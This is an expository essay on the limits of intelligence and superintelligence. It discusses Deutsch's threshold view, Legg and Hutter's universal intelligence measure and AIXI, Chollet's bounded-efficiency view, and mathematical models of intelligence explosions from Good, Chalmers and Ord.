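Neither argument is sufficient. Two beings can both learn by guesswork and criticism even if one makes guesses that would never occur to the other. And a thing is not supernatural just because some creature cannot understand it. Dogs don't understand the tides, but the tides still obey natural law. Deutsch would reply that dogs are below the threshold and we are above it, but that assumes there is only one threshold, which he has to show.

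### Running a program without understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are fluent, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. If the rule book instead contained the program of a superintelligence, the man could write out its discoveries, symbol by symbol, without understanding any of them.

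A defender of the threshold view can reply that the whole system of man, rules and notes does the understanding. That may be true, but then Egan's very large notebook contains a second mind, and the human only does clerical work for it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* says that as a kindergartner he could have learned every symbol manipulation in Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false. But he would not have known why he was doing any of it, and if he had forgotten a rule, he could not have worked it out again.

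The clerk would also need a great deal of time. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A person who did one operation every second, without sleeping, would take about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. The memory required can also be unattainable. With the methods known today, describing an arbitrary state of a 300-part quantum computer on an ordinary one takes about 10^90 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A theorem can assume enough time and memory for any computation, but people would not have enough for computations like these.

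Invention is harder still, because an inventor must find a program before running it. A person could in principle list every program and try each in turn, but there are about 10^301 programs of just 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text. We admire an inventor's ability to reach a good idea without that search.

Deutsch himself may supply the best evidence against the step from computing to understanding. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that someone could program an ape's brain with a fully human intellect, though this would take intricate changes to its neurons. He thinks the ape's smaller memory would not matter much, because people use only part of theirs at any one time. If he is right, ape brains are already good enough as computers, yet no ape understands quantum theory, so the difference between us and apes is the program.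 Turing's work does not imply that the human program is the last one that makes such a difference.

### Chimpanzees and people

Both sides cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. People who expect a superintelligence to think thoughts that we cannot take the comparison to show that a modest change in a brain can open up whole fields of thought, and that a further change might do so again. Deutsch takes the same gap as evidence for his threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not, and which can be crossed only once.

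The science writer John Horgan sides with Rees in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* He argues that natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He adds that even most physicists cannot make sense of quantum mechanics and accept it because its predictions work. His point about natural selection is a reason to doubt that we can understand everything, but it does not show that we can't, since we can read even though our ancestors did not evolve to do so.

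Deutsch argues that, as humans evolved, selection favoured people who could copy complex skills, such as making fire, and that nobody can copy a new and complex skill without working out what each part of it is for. The ability to explain things would then have evolved with the ability to imitate. This is a plausible account of how evolution could produce a general ability without selecting for it, but it doesn't establish how general the ability is.

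The comparison cannot settle whether intelligence is a condition that a mind either meets or does not, because it includes only one case. A single step up in intelligence does not show whether further steps are possible.

Differences between people are a better test, and they are awkward for Deutsch. Patel pointed out that 21 to 24 percent of Americans in a national survey fell into the lowest level of literacy, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could, barring brain damage. He said their "software", meaning their existing ideas, interests and culture, holds them back, and they would have to learn much more than the physics. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that an unknown factor might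 explain this, such as the way adults treat a child at a certain age.

Patel has the stronger argument, since Deutsch has no evidence for the unknown factor. But whether the cause is hardware or software matters less than either of them supposes. If a person's software keeps quantum computing out of reach for a lifetime, that person is as unable to do it as someone limited by hardware.

### What the threshold view rules out

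*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster or better at the things humans can do.

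Thinking faster and adding more thinkers are not interchangeable. According to the guide, a person who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one.

Deutsch and Egan do not object to speed or collective superintelligence. They can even accept quality superintelligence as the guide describes it, because the description includes the words "in practice". But they deny that any thought would stay beyond a human being who had unlimited time, memory and teaching. Bostrom partly agrees with them. He holds that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually create the others, so all three can indirectly do the same things.

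Quality is harder to define. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as being "qualitatively much more intelligent" than a human mind at equal or greater speed, which doesn't explain what the qualitative difference is. Chess offers a clearer example. A commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan* notes that the program Rybka is about 400 Elo points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware. A lead of that size gives an expected score of about 91 percent. Because the speed and memory are the same, the difference comes from the quality of the program.

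More speed can sometimes make up for lower quality. By a common rule of thumb from that period, doubling the speed of a chess program added 50 to 70 rating points, so Chessmaster would have needed to run between 50 and 250 times faster to catch up. This is the most convincing case for the threshold view, since the weaker program can match the stronger one if it has enough time. But chess programs work by search, which benefits unusually well from extra time. Nobody knows how many extra years of thinking would have let an average physicist of 1905 do what Einstein did, or whether any number would have been enough.

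### A career in a day and a half

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how a machine might think 10,000 times faster than a person. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If it took 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine switching a billion times a second would still be 10,000 times faster. They present this to illustrate what physics allows, and acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation goes into whether a neuron fires. "10,000 times faster" has a clear meaning, unlike "10,000 times smarter", because speed has units and a true zero.

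At 10,000 times human speed, a mind would get through a 40-year career in 35 hours. In a year, it would get through 10,000 years of thought, about twice the length of recorded history. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom, who imagines such a mind writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon and watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. The teacup example is slightly exaggerated, since a cup falling one metre hits the floor in 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.

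Whether this faster mind is more intelligent than we are, or only better equipped, depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is efficiency at learning, as Chollet defines it, speed adds nothing, because the mind still needs as much experience to acquire a skill. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, speed adds a great deal, because many goals have deadlines.

The mind can do the same things under either definition. Suppose it sums up its 40 years in ten books of 100,000 words each. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 69 hours to read them, and by then the mind would have had time for nearly two more careers. A commenter in *Greg Egan and the incomprehensible* describes a similar view, that faster machines would overwhelm us in practice, but "slow them down and we're equals". The commenter first credited this view to Egan, then decided it was probably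 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's.

The choice of word matters more for what people could do in response. If the gap is only in equipment, they might hope to buy the same equipment. Deutsch calls it a fallacy to worry about AGIs running on ever better hardware because, he says, the same technology will speed up human thought. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, and the doubt seems reasonable. A fast computer speeds up calculation, but its owner still reads the results at 240 words a minute. Even if engineers eventually overcome that limit, people would be at a disadvantage until then.

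### Intelligence as a fit

Both the threshold view and the view of intelligence as a substance place intelligence inside the mind. On a relational view, it is a fit between a mind, its tools and its surroundings. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued something close to this in 1998. Their example was a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook and uses it as other people use their memories. They saw no good reason to count the notebook as outside his mind. Deutsch quotes a similar remark by Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

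Historical evidence gives the relational view some support. According to Deutsch, people with brains capable of human thought made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. His explanation, that their cultures crushed any attempt at novelty, is speculative, but a capable brain was clearly not enough for progress. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* cites the Spanish conquistadors as people who dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, with no important difference in their brains.

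On this view, people can become more intelligent without any change to their minds. Deutsch mentions a company with 5,000 doors, each labelled in a different language. If the company relabelled them all in one language that its staff could read, the staff would find their way around much better with the same brains. People can also lose intelligence in this relational sense, as an expert would if she moved to a place where her instruments didn't work and nobody spoke her language.

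More of this kind of intelligence means a better fit with particular surroundings, which can mean a worse fit with others. Improvement on a fixed task also has a limit. Once everyone at the company goes to the right door on the first try, neither a better sign nor a better brain can improve the result. A mind that keeps meeting new surroundings, or that makes new tools and so changes what it can attempt, has no such obvious limit.

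The relational view leaves out that some minds can do much more than others to create their own fit, even though fit depends on all three parts. A chimpanzee in a university library with all of a physicist's books and instruments will not learn physics, while a physicist alone on an island will soon be making tools. Superintelligence would be an extreme case of this ability to create fit.

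## Is there a greatest possible intelligence?

Some tasks have a level of performance that no mind can exceed. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended this idea to every task that a computer program can describe. On their measure, intelligence has a maximum, though no machine can reach it. Which agent counts as the most intelligent depends on a choice that nobody has found a principled way to make.

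### A coin and a game

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and each flip is independent. A player who always calls heads will be right 70 percent of the time on average. No mind can do better by studying earlier flips, because they carry no information about the next one beyond the coin's bias. A player who tries to match the coin by calling heads on a random 70 percent of flips and tails on the rest will be right only 58 percent of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

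Intelligence still helps a player discover the bias. Over 10,000 flips, a player who knew the bias from the start would average 7,000 correct calls. One who guessed at random for 100 flips before noticing the bias would average 6,980, and one who noticed after 20 flips would average 6,996. Even a perfect learner could beat the quicker of these two by only about 4 calls on average.

The ceiling depends on what the player can observe. A player who could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might well beat 70 percent. Statisticians call the remaining 30 percent irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for a player limited to the given information.

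Skill at noughts and crosses is limited for a different reason. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of this game. There are 255,168 possible games, so a computer can check them all and find a strategy that never loses. Even the most intelligent opponent can at best draw against it. A player can beat weak opponents more often by steering them towards positions where they tend to make mistakes, but there is also a best way to do that against any given opponent.

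Chess also has an optimal strategy, which a player could find in principle by following every line of play to its end. That is far beyond any existing computer. Hutter writes that in a world of chess, players could keep getting closer to optimal play without ever reaching it.

### A score across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would cover any task and any kind of agent, from a fly to a chatbot. In their framework, an agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then acts again. The environment is whatever turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards, such as a coin, a chess opponent or a stock market. The agent's universal intelligence is

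$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that fixes its next action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
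- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular universal computer, called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has about one millionth.

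The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question, which asks what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when $k$ is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when $k$ is 5. The test marks 10 as correct because it rewards expecting simple patterns, and the universal measure does the same.

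Narrow experts do badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score, since chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and repeats the best one 90 percent of the time. The crude agent scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

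### The agent at the top

An agent's total score cannot exceed 1, because its expected reward in any environment is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The limit on the weights comes from Legg and Hutter's coding system, in which no complete program is the beginning of another. If the reference machine's input bits were chosen by fair coin flips, the chance of producing a particular 10-bit program would be 1 in 1,024, which is that program's weight. Any sequence of flips can begin with at most one complete program, so the chances for all programs add up to at most 1.

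This limit comes partly from Legg and Hutter's definition, which caps the reward an environment can give. They capped it to avoid choosing how much less a distant reward should count than an immediate one. If environments could give unlimited reward, the sum might have no maximum.

Even with the cap, the best possible score is below 1, because an agent has to make its first move before it has seen anything that could tell it which environment it is in. For example, of two equally simple environments, one might give a reward of 1 only if the first move is left, and the other only if it is right. If each has a weight of 1/8, an agent that knew which one it was in would score 1/4 across the pair, but every real agent scores at most 1/8.

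AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, does as well as an agent can without knowing which environment it is in. It starts by considering every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted what it saw. It then calculates the weighted average reward that each possible course of action would earn across all of them, and takes the first step of the best one. An agent's universal intelligence is this same average, calculated before any observations, so no agent can score higher than AIXI, which always maximises it.

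A perfect score on this measure does not guarantee success. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note, any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI, given the same evidence, would presumably say yes and be shot.

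### Why no machine can reach the ceiling

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string of symbols. If one could, someone could write a slightly longer program that used it to search through all possible strings in order and print the first whose complexity was more than a million bits. If this new program were 10,000 bits long, 10,000 bits would be enough to produce a string that, by definition, needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

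The universal measure and AIXI both depend on these complexities, so nobody can compute either exactly. According to Legg and Hutter, AIXI would be infeasible in practice even if the complexities were known, because it considers every possible future in every environment. The measure is easier to approximate, and Legg and Hutter suggested doing so by testing agents on a large random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value without ever finishing.

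In theory, machines can come as close to the maximum as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. Their proof uses a machine with a table that lists AIXI's response to everything that could happen over a fixed number of initial steps. If the table covers enough steps, later rewards are too small to matter. But with ten possible observations at each step, a table covering 100 steps would need about 10^100 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof also shows only that a suitable table exists, not how to fill it in.

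On this measure, therefore, every program is less intelligent than some other program, but all of them stay below a fixed ceiling, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 keeps rising but stays below 1. There is a most intelligent agent, but it is not a program that a machine could run.

### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. For example, a machine with a built-in instruction for chess can describe chess in a few bits. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine changes the complexity by no more than the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter thought this gave their measure some protection against the choice of machine, although they acknowledged that a different machine could change how agents rank. The protection is weak because complexity appears in the formula as an exponent,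 so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. In a simplified version of their construction, one environment gives an agent full reward as long as it does nothing, and no reward ever again once it acts. Suppose we choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and all others together 0.001. An agent that never does anything scores at least 0.999, and no other agent can beat it by more than 0.001. Even a brilliant agent scores at most 0.001 if it acts on its first move. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some reference machine puts that policy near the top, and that some other machine puts the original AIXI near the bottom.

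A system that only makes predictions can recover from a bad reference machine, because it keeps observing what happens next. But an agent learns only about the actions it tries. If AIXI begins almost certain that any departure from a routine will end all future reward, it will stick to the routine and never find out that it was wrong.

Dropping the weights does not help. One agent outranks another under any weighting if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. A person outranks a worm only if we restrict the comparison to certain environments, such as those that resemble our world, or give them most of the weight.

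Hutter did not abandon the measure. He and Leike call the machines in their proofs unnatural and hope that their results will guide a search for natural ones. In one attempt, they report, Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines based on how easily they imitate each other, and found that none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone still has to choose the standard. Judging by their figures, this test would probably also accept some bad machines, since the do-nothing machine above could imitate an ordinary one with about 10 extra bits.

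Legg and Hutter gave a better defence in their 2007 paper. They expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which can handle a wide range of environments. This is plausible, but they did not prove it. Both evidently still find the ideal useful, since a 2026 paper they co-wrote with Genewein and colleagues describes it as "theoretically well understood".

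Other critics object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on making decisions with missing data, supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If simple explanations are not more likely to be true, there is no special reason to call an agent that expects them the most intelligent. Legg and Hutter have shown only that there is a greatest possible intelligence for each choice of weights.

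### Chollet's ball

François Chollet also thinks that intelligence has a maximum, but he measures it differently. In a post that Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls it a misconception to see intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height. He describes it as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference.

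The post, from 2026, builds on his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning, for which Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had given a formula. In outline, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

to the total, and the tasks are weighted by how much we value them. Priors are the part of the solution that the system had before it began to learn. Experience is the relevant new information it received along the way. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution has to go beyond what would have been enough for the training examples. A developer who buys skill with enormous amounts of training data makes the system more skilful without making it more intelligent in this sense.

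A ratio like this could have a maximum. Suppose a player has to find a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. Going through the numbers one at a time takes about 500 questions on average. A better player halves the range each time and never needs more than ten. No strategy can guarantee success in nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. A player who never needs more than eleven can therefore lower that limit by only one question.

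According to Towell, Chollet thinks that humans are close to the upper bound on intelligence, and that people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, from external tools. To support the claim that humans are near the bound, Towell cites scores on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. People scored about 85 percent, and AI systems scored much lower. AI models have since reached about the human level on the original ARC puzzles.

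But a high score doesn't establish a high conversion ratio, since these models had learned from far more text than any person could read. The puzzles may also be too narrow a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they could measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

Towell's main objection is that the ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and he argues that a notebook does not remove this limit because it stores facts without letting anyone consider hundreds of them together. His example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from thousands of interactions between its parts.

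The theorem is weaker support than it appears, because "all possible problems" includes a vast number with no pattern to learn, whereas the real world has patterns. AlphaFold is also a poor example of efficient learning, because its developers trained it on well over 100,000 known protein structures. But Chollet's own 2019 paper gives Towell some support. It reports that people are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points. When asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People also cope well with puzzles in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet compared human intelligence to physical fitness, which is general by human standards but of little use on the surface of Venus. He therefore rejected Legg and Hutter's single scale and argued for measuring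 intelligence over the tasks that matter to people.

Even if Chollet is right about the bound, it applies only to the ratio. Two equally efficient learners will have very different abilities if one has had a million times as much experience. AlphaFold can do something that no unaided person can, however efficiently it learns. *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, casts doubt on the idea that intelligence, as ordinarily understood, is just efficient learning. Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, a learner near the bound may still have plenty of room for improvement.

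### Small gains near a ceiling

Further improvement can still matter when performance is close to a ceiling. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the whole project. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 0.004 percent of such projects. One that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will finish about 37 percent, more than 8,000 times as many.

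| Success at each step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 1,000 steps | 1/(1 − p) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 0.004% | 100 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% | 10,000 | 9.2 |

The effect depends on the length of the project. Over 10 steps, the same improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the success rate only from 90 to 99 percent. The effect also depends on mistakes being fatal. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right at first, but repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, does as well as one that gets 99.9 percent right. Real projects usually allow some repairs, so the example exaggerates the value of most small improvements.

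Hutter similarly suggests that in a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He admits that the analogy with sport is weak.

The last two columns of the table show that a bounded score can be rewritten on a scale with no upper limit. If $p$ is the chance of success, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Hutter considers another such scale, $1/(1-I)$, for a chess program whose intelligence $I$ rises towards a perfect score of 1. The program's intelligence goes to infinity on this scale, but he doubts that this is a real explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that gains 0.001 on it is only a tiny bit more intelligent.

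For a long project, the unbounded scale is arguably more natural. If $p$ is the chance of getting a step right, $1/(1-p)$ is the average number of steps up to and including the first mistake, which is useful for planning the project. Stretching the scale would be pointless for the biased coin. We could invent a scale on which 70 percent became infinity, but a player who went from 69.9 to 70 percent would gain only one correct call in a thousand flips. A new scale doesn't remove the ceiling either, since no one can outperform the best possible player, whether we write the perfect score as 1 or as infinity.

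### Speed at the ceiling

Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for how long an agent thinks, because the environment waits for each action. An agent that takes a century over every move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second. In practice, a perfect player of noughts and crosses who needed an hour for each move would run out of time and lose to a much weaker player if the game had a chess clock.

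In his 2012 paper, Hutter asks whether more speed amounts to more intelligence. If an agent and its surroundings speed up together, the agent notices no difference. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it receives less new information for each hour of its thinking, and there may be a limit to what it can do with that information. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent can make better-informed decisions but has less time to reason about them.

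Hutter then considers two programs that always give the same answers, one faster than the other, and asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. He concludes only that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence, partly because many programs give better answers when they have more computing power. A faster machine may therefore behave more intelligently as well as more quickly. The line becomes clear at a ceiling of intelligence, where agents already make the best possible decisions with the information they have and can differ only in their speed and in what they know.

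If we were already close to the ceiling, we could understand a much faster mind by recording its activities and playing them back slowly. Hutter thinks we are probably not that close, but he cannot rule it out. He points out that dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people more intelligent than dogs, for reasons other than speed alone, and he sees no good reason for the progression to stop near us. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank on the universal measure. They thought that humans would do well in very simple environments, but that our brains might be too specialised for processing human senses for us to score much higher than some learning programs.

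## Can self-improvement raise intelligence without end?

Many people who expect machine intelligence to keep rising expect machines to design the improvements themselves. The argument goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

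### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned this into an argument with premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
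4. So there will be AI++.

By "soon" he means within decades, and he assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision gets in the way.

The third premise depends on a further one, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: **each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.** Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent again, and the fiftieth machine will be 117 times as intelligent as its human ancestors. (Chalmers assumes for simplicity that such ratios mean something.)

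If the thesis fails, machines can go on improving forever while their total gain stays small. Suppose the gain in intelligence halves with each new machine, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the people who built the first. Chalmers thought denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument.

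His own evidence for it is thin. He compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person, and says that a fairly small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the returns will continue over many generations of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. Both replies seem right, and the second suggests that Good's argument depends on design ability rather than intelligence in general.

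### A growth equation

Several researchers have modelled self-improvement with an equation that economists use for growth. The philosopher Toby Ord examines it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

$A$ is the capability of AI, $dA/dt$ is how fast it is rising, and $k$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $r$ is how strongly existing capability speeds up further gains. If $k$ is 1 and $A$ starts at 1, the equation gives these results:

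| $r$ | Formula for $A$ | At $t = 0.9$ | At $t = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 + t$ | 1.9 | 11 |
| 1/2 | $(1 + t/2)^2$ | 2.1 | 36 |
| 1 | $e^t$ | 2.5 | 22,026 |
| 2 | $1/(1 - t)$ | 10 | no value |

Each doubling takes longer than the last when $r$ is below 1, the same time when $r$ is exactly 1 (exponential growth), and less time when $r$ is above 1. If $r$ is 2, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. $A$ is 100 at $t = 0.99$, 1,000 at $t = 0.999$ and infinite at $t = 1$.

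The threshold at $r = 1$ matters less than it seems to. If $r$ is 1.01, $A$ becomes infinite at $t = 100$. If $r$ is 0.99, $A$ never becomes infinite and its percentage growth rate falls from the start, but it still rises by a factor of about $10^{30}$ by $t = 100$. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish these two cases.

The equation also lets $A$ eventually pass every level for any value of $r$, though extremely slowly when $r$ is negative. As with the Epoch index, this lack of a ceiling comes from the formula and is not evidence that intelligence has no maximum.

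### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In this equation, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of $A$. His counterexample is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A$$

If $A$ starts at 2, the solution is $A = 2^{e^t}$. The first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. $A$ reaches $2^{1{,}000}$ at $t = 6.9$ and $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ at $t = 13.8$. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit, so $A$ never becomes infinite in a finite time.

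Growth like this could occur if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same formula because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that only a narrow range of formulas produces this kind of growth. His other correction to the standard model matters more.

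### The time round the loop

Improvement is continuous in the equation, but AI systems improve in steps. A developer designs a model, trains it and puts it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, there are only finitely many steps before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains become.

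Suppose, for example, that each generation takes a year and adds $A^2$ to capability $A$. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. That is very fast, but in the continuous version of the same model, capability becomes infinite after one year, when the yearly version has only reached 2.

Self-improvement can reach infinite capability in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, even a gain of one unit of capability per generation is enough. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, described a case like this in 1985, in which computing speed doubles every two years and programs running on the chips replace the people who design them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many take four years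 in total. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and adds that the known laws of physics would stop it.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Replacing today's machines for printing chips could take decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that organises its work. But these fast loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Growth would then be faster than exponential for a while but would not become infinite.

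### Where the model fails

Such a model must have stopped describing the world by the time it reaches infinity. At $t = 2$, for instance, the formula $1/(1-t)$ gives a capability of −1, which is meaningless. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. Proponents believe only that the curve might fit for a time, perhaps across many orders of magnitude.

World population is a good example of how extrapolating from past growth can go wrong. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which population became infinite in 2026. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion, and the projections he cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model was a curve fitted to past data, which gave no indication of when growth would slow.

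Some measures of capability can become infinite without anything strange happening. For example, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite when accuracy reaches 100 percent. Ord similarly says that an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but that the system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

The choice of scale can affect whether growth counts as exponential, as it did with the Epoch index, but it often doesn't affect whether capability reaches infinity. For example, if $A$ becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

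Ord expects real growth to level off, and he lists several places where it might:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments, and it could still lose a game that was stacked against it.
- There may be a limit to how much intelligence a given amount of resources can support. The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
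- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm for the same hardware.
- Training data may lack information that an AI needs for some skills, especially what people never put into words.
- The first self-improving systems may have weaknesses that stall the process before any of this matters.

Several of these are limits on a particular technology, and a new technology could lift them. An intelligence explosion stops at the lowest limit it meets. Ord points out that this might be well short of the limit of intelligence itself, although discussions of superintelligence often assume that the explosion will stop only there and treat the result as perfectly rational or all-knowing. In the scenario he finds plausible, AI first speeds up research until the generation time reaches its minimum. Progress then continues at a steady, much faster exponential rate,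 and finally flattens out.

### More workers or better ones

Many recent models do not describe intelligence at all. They start with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is each one's productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 because some researchers may duplicate each other's work, in which case doubling their number less than doubles the output. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $L$ stays fixed and $\beta$ is above 0, growth is slower than exponential.

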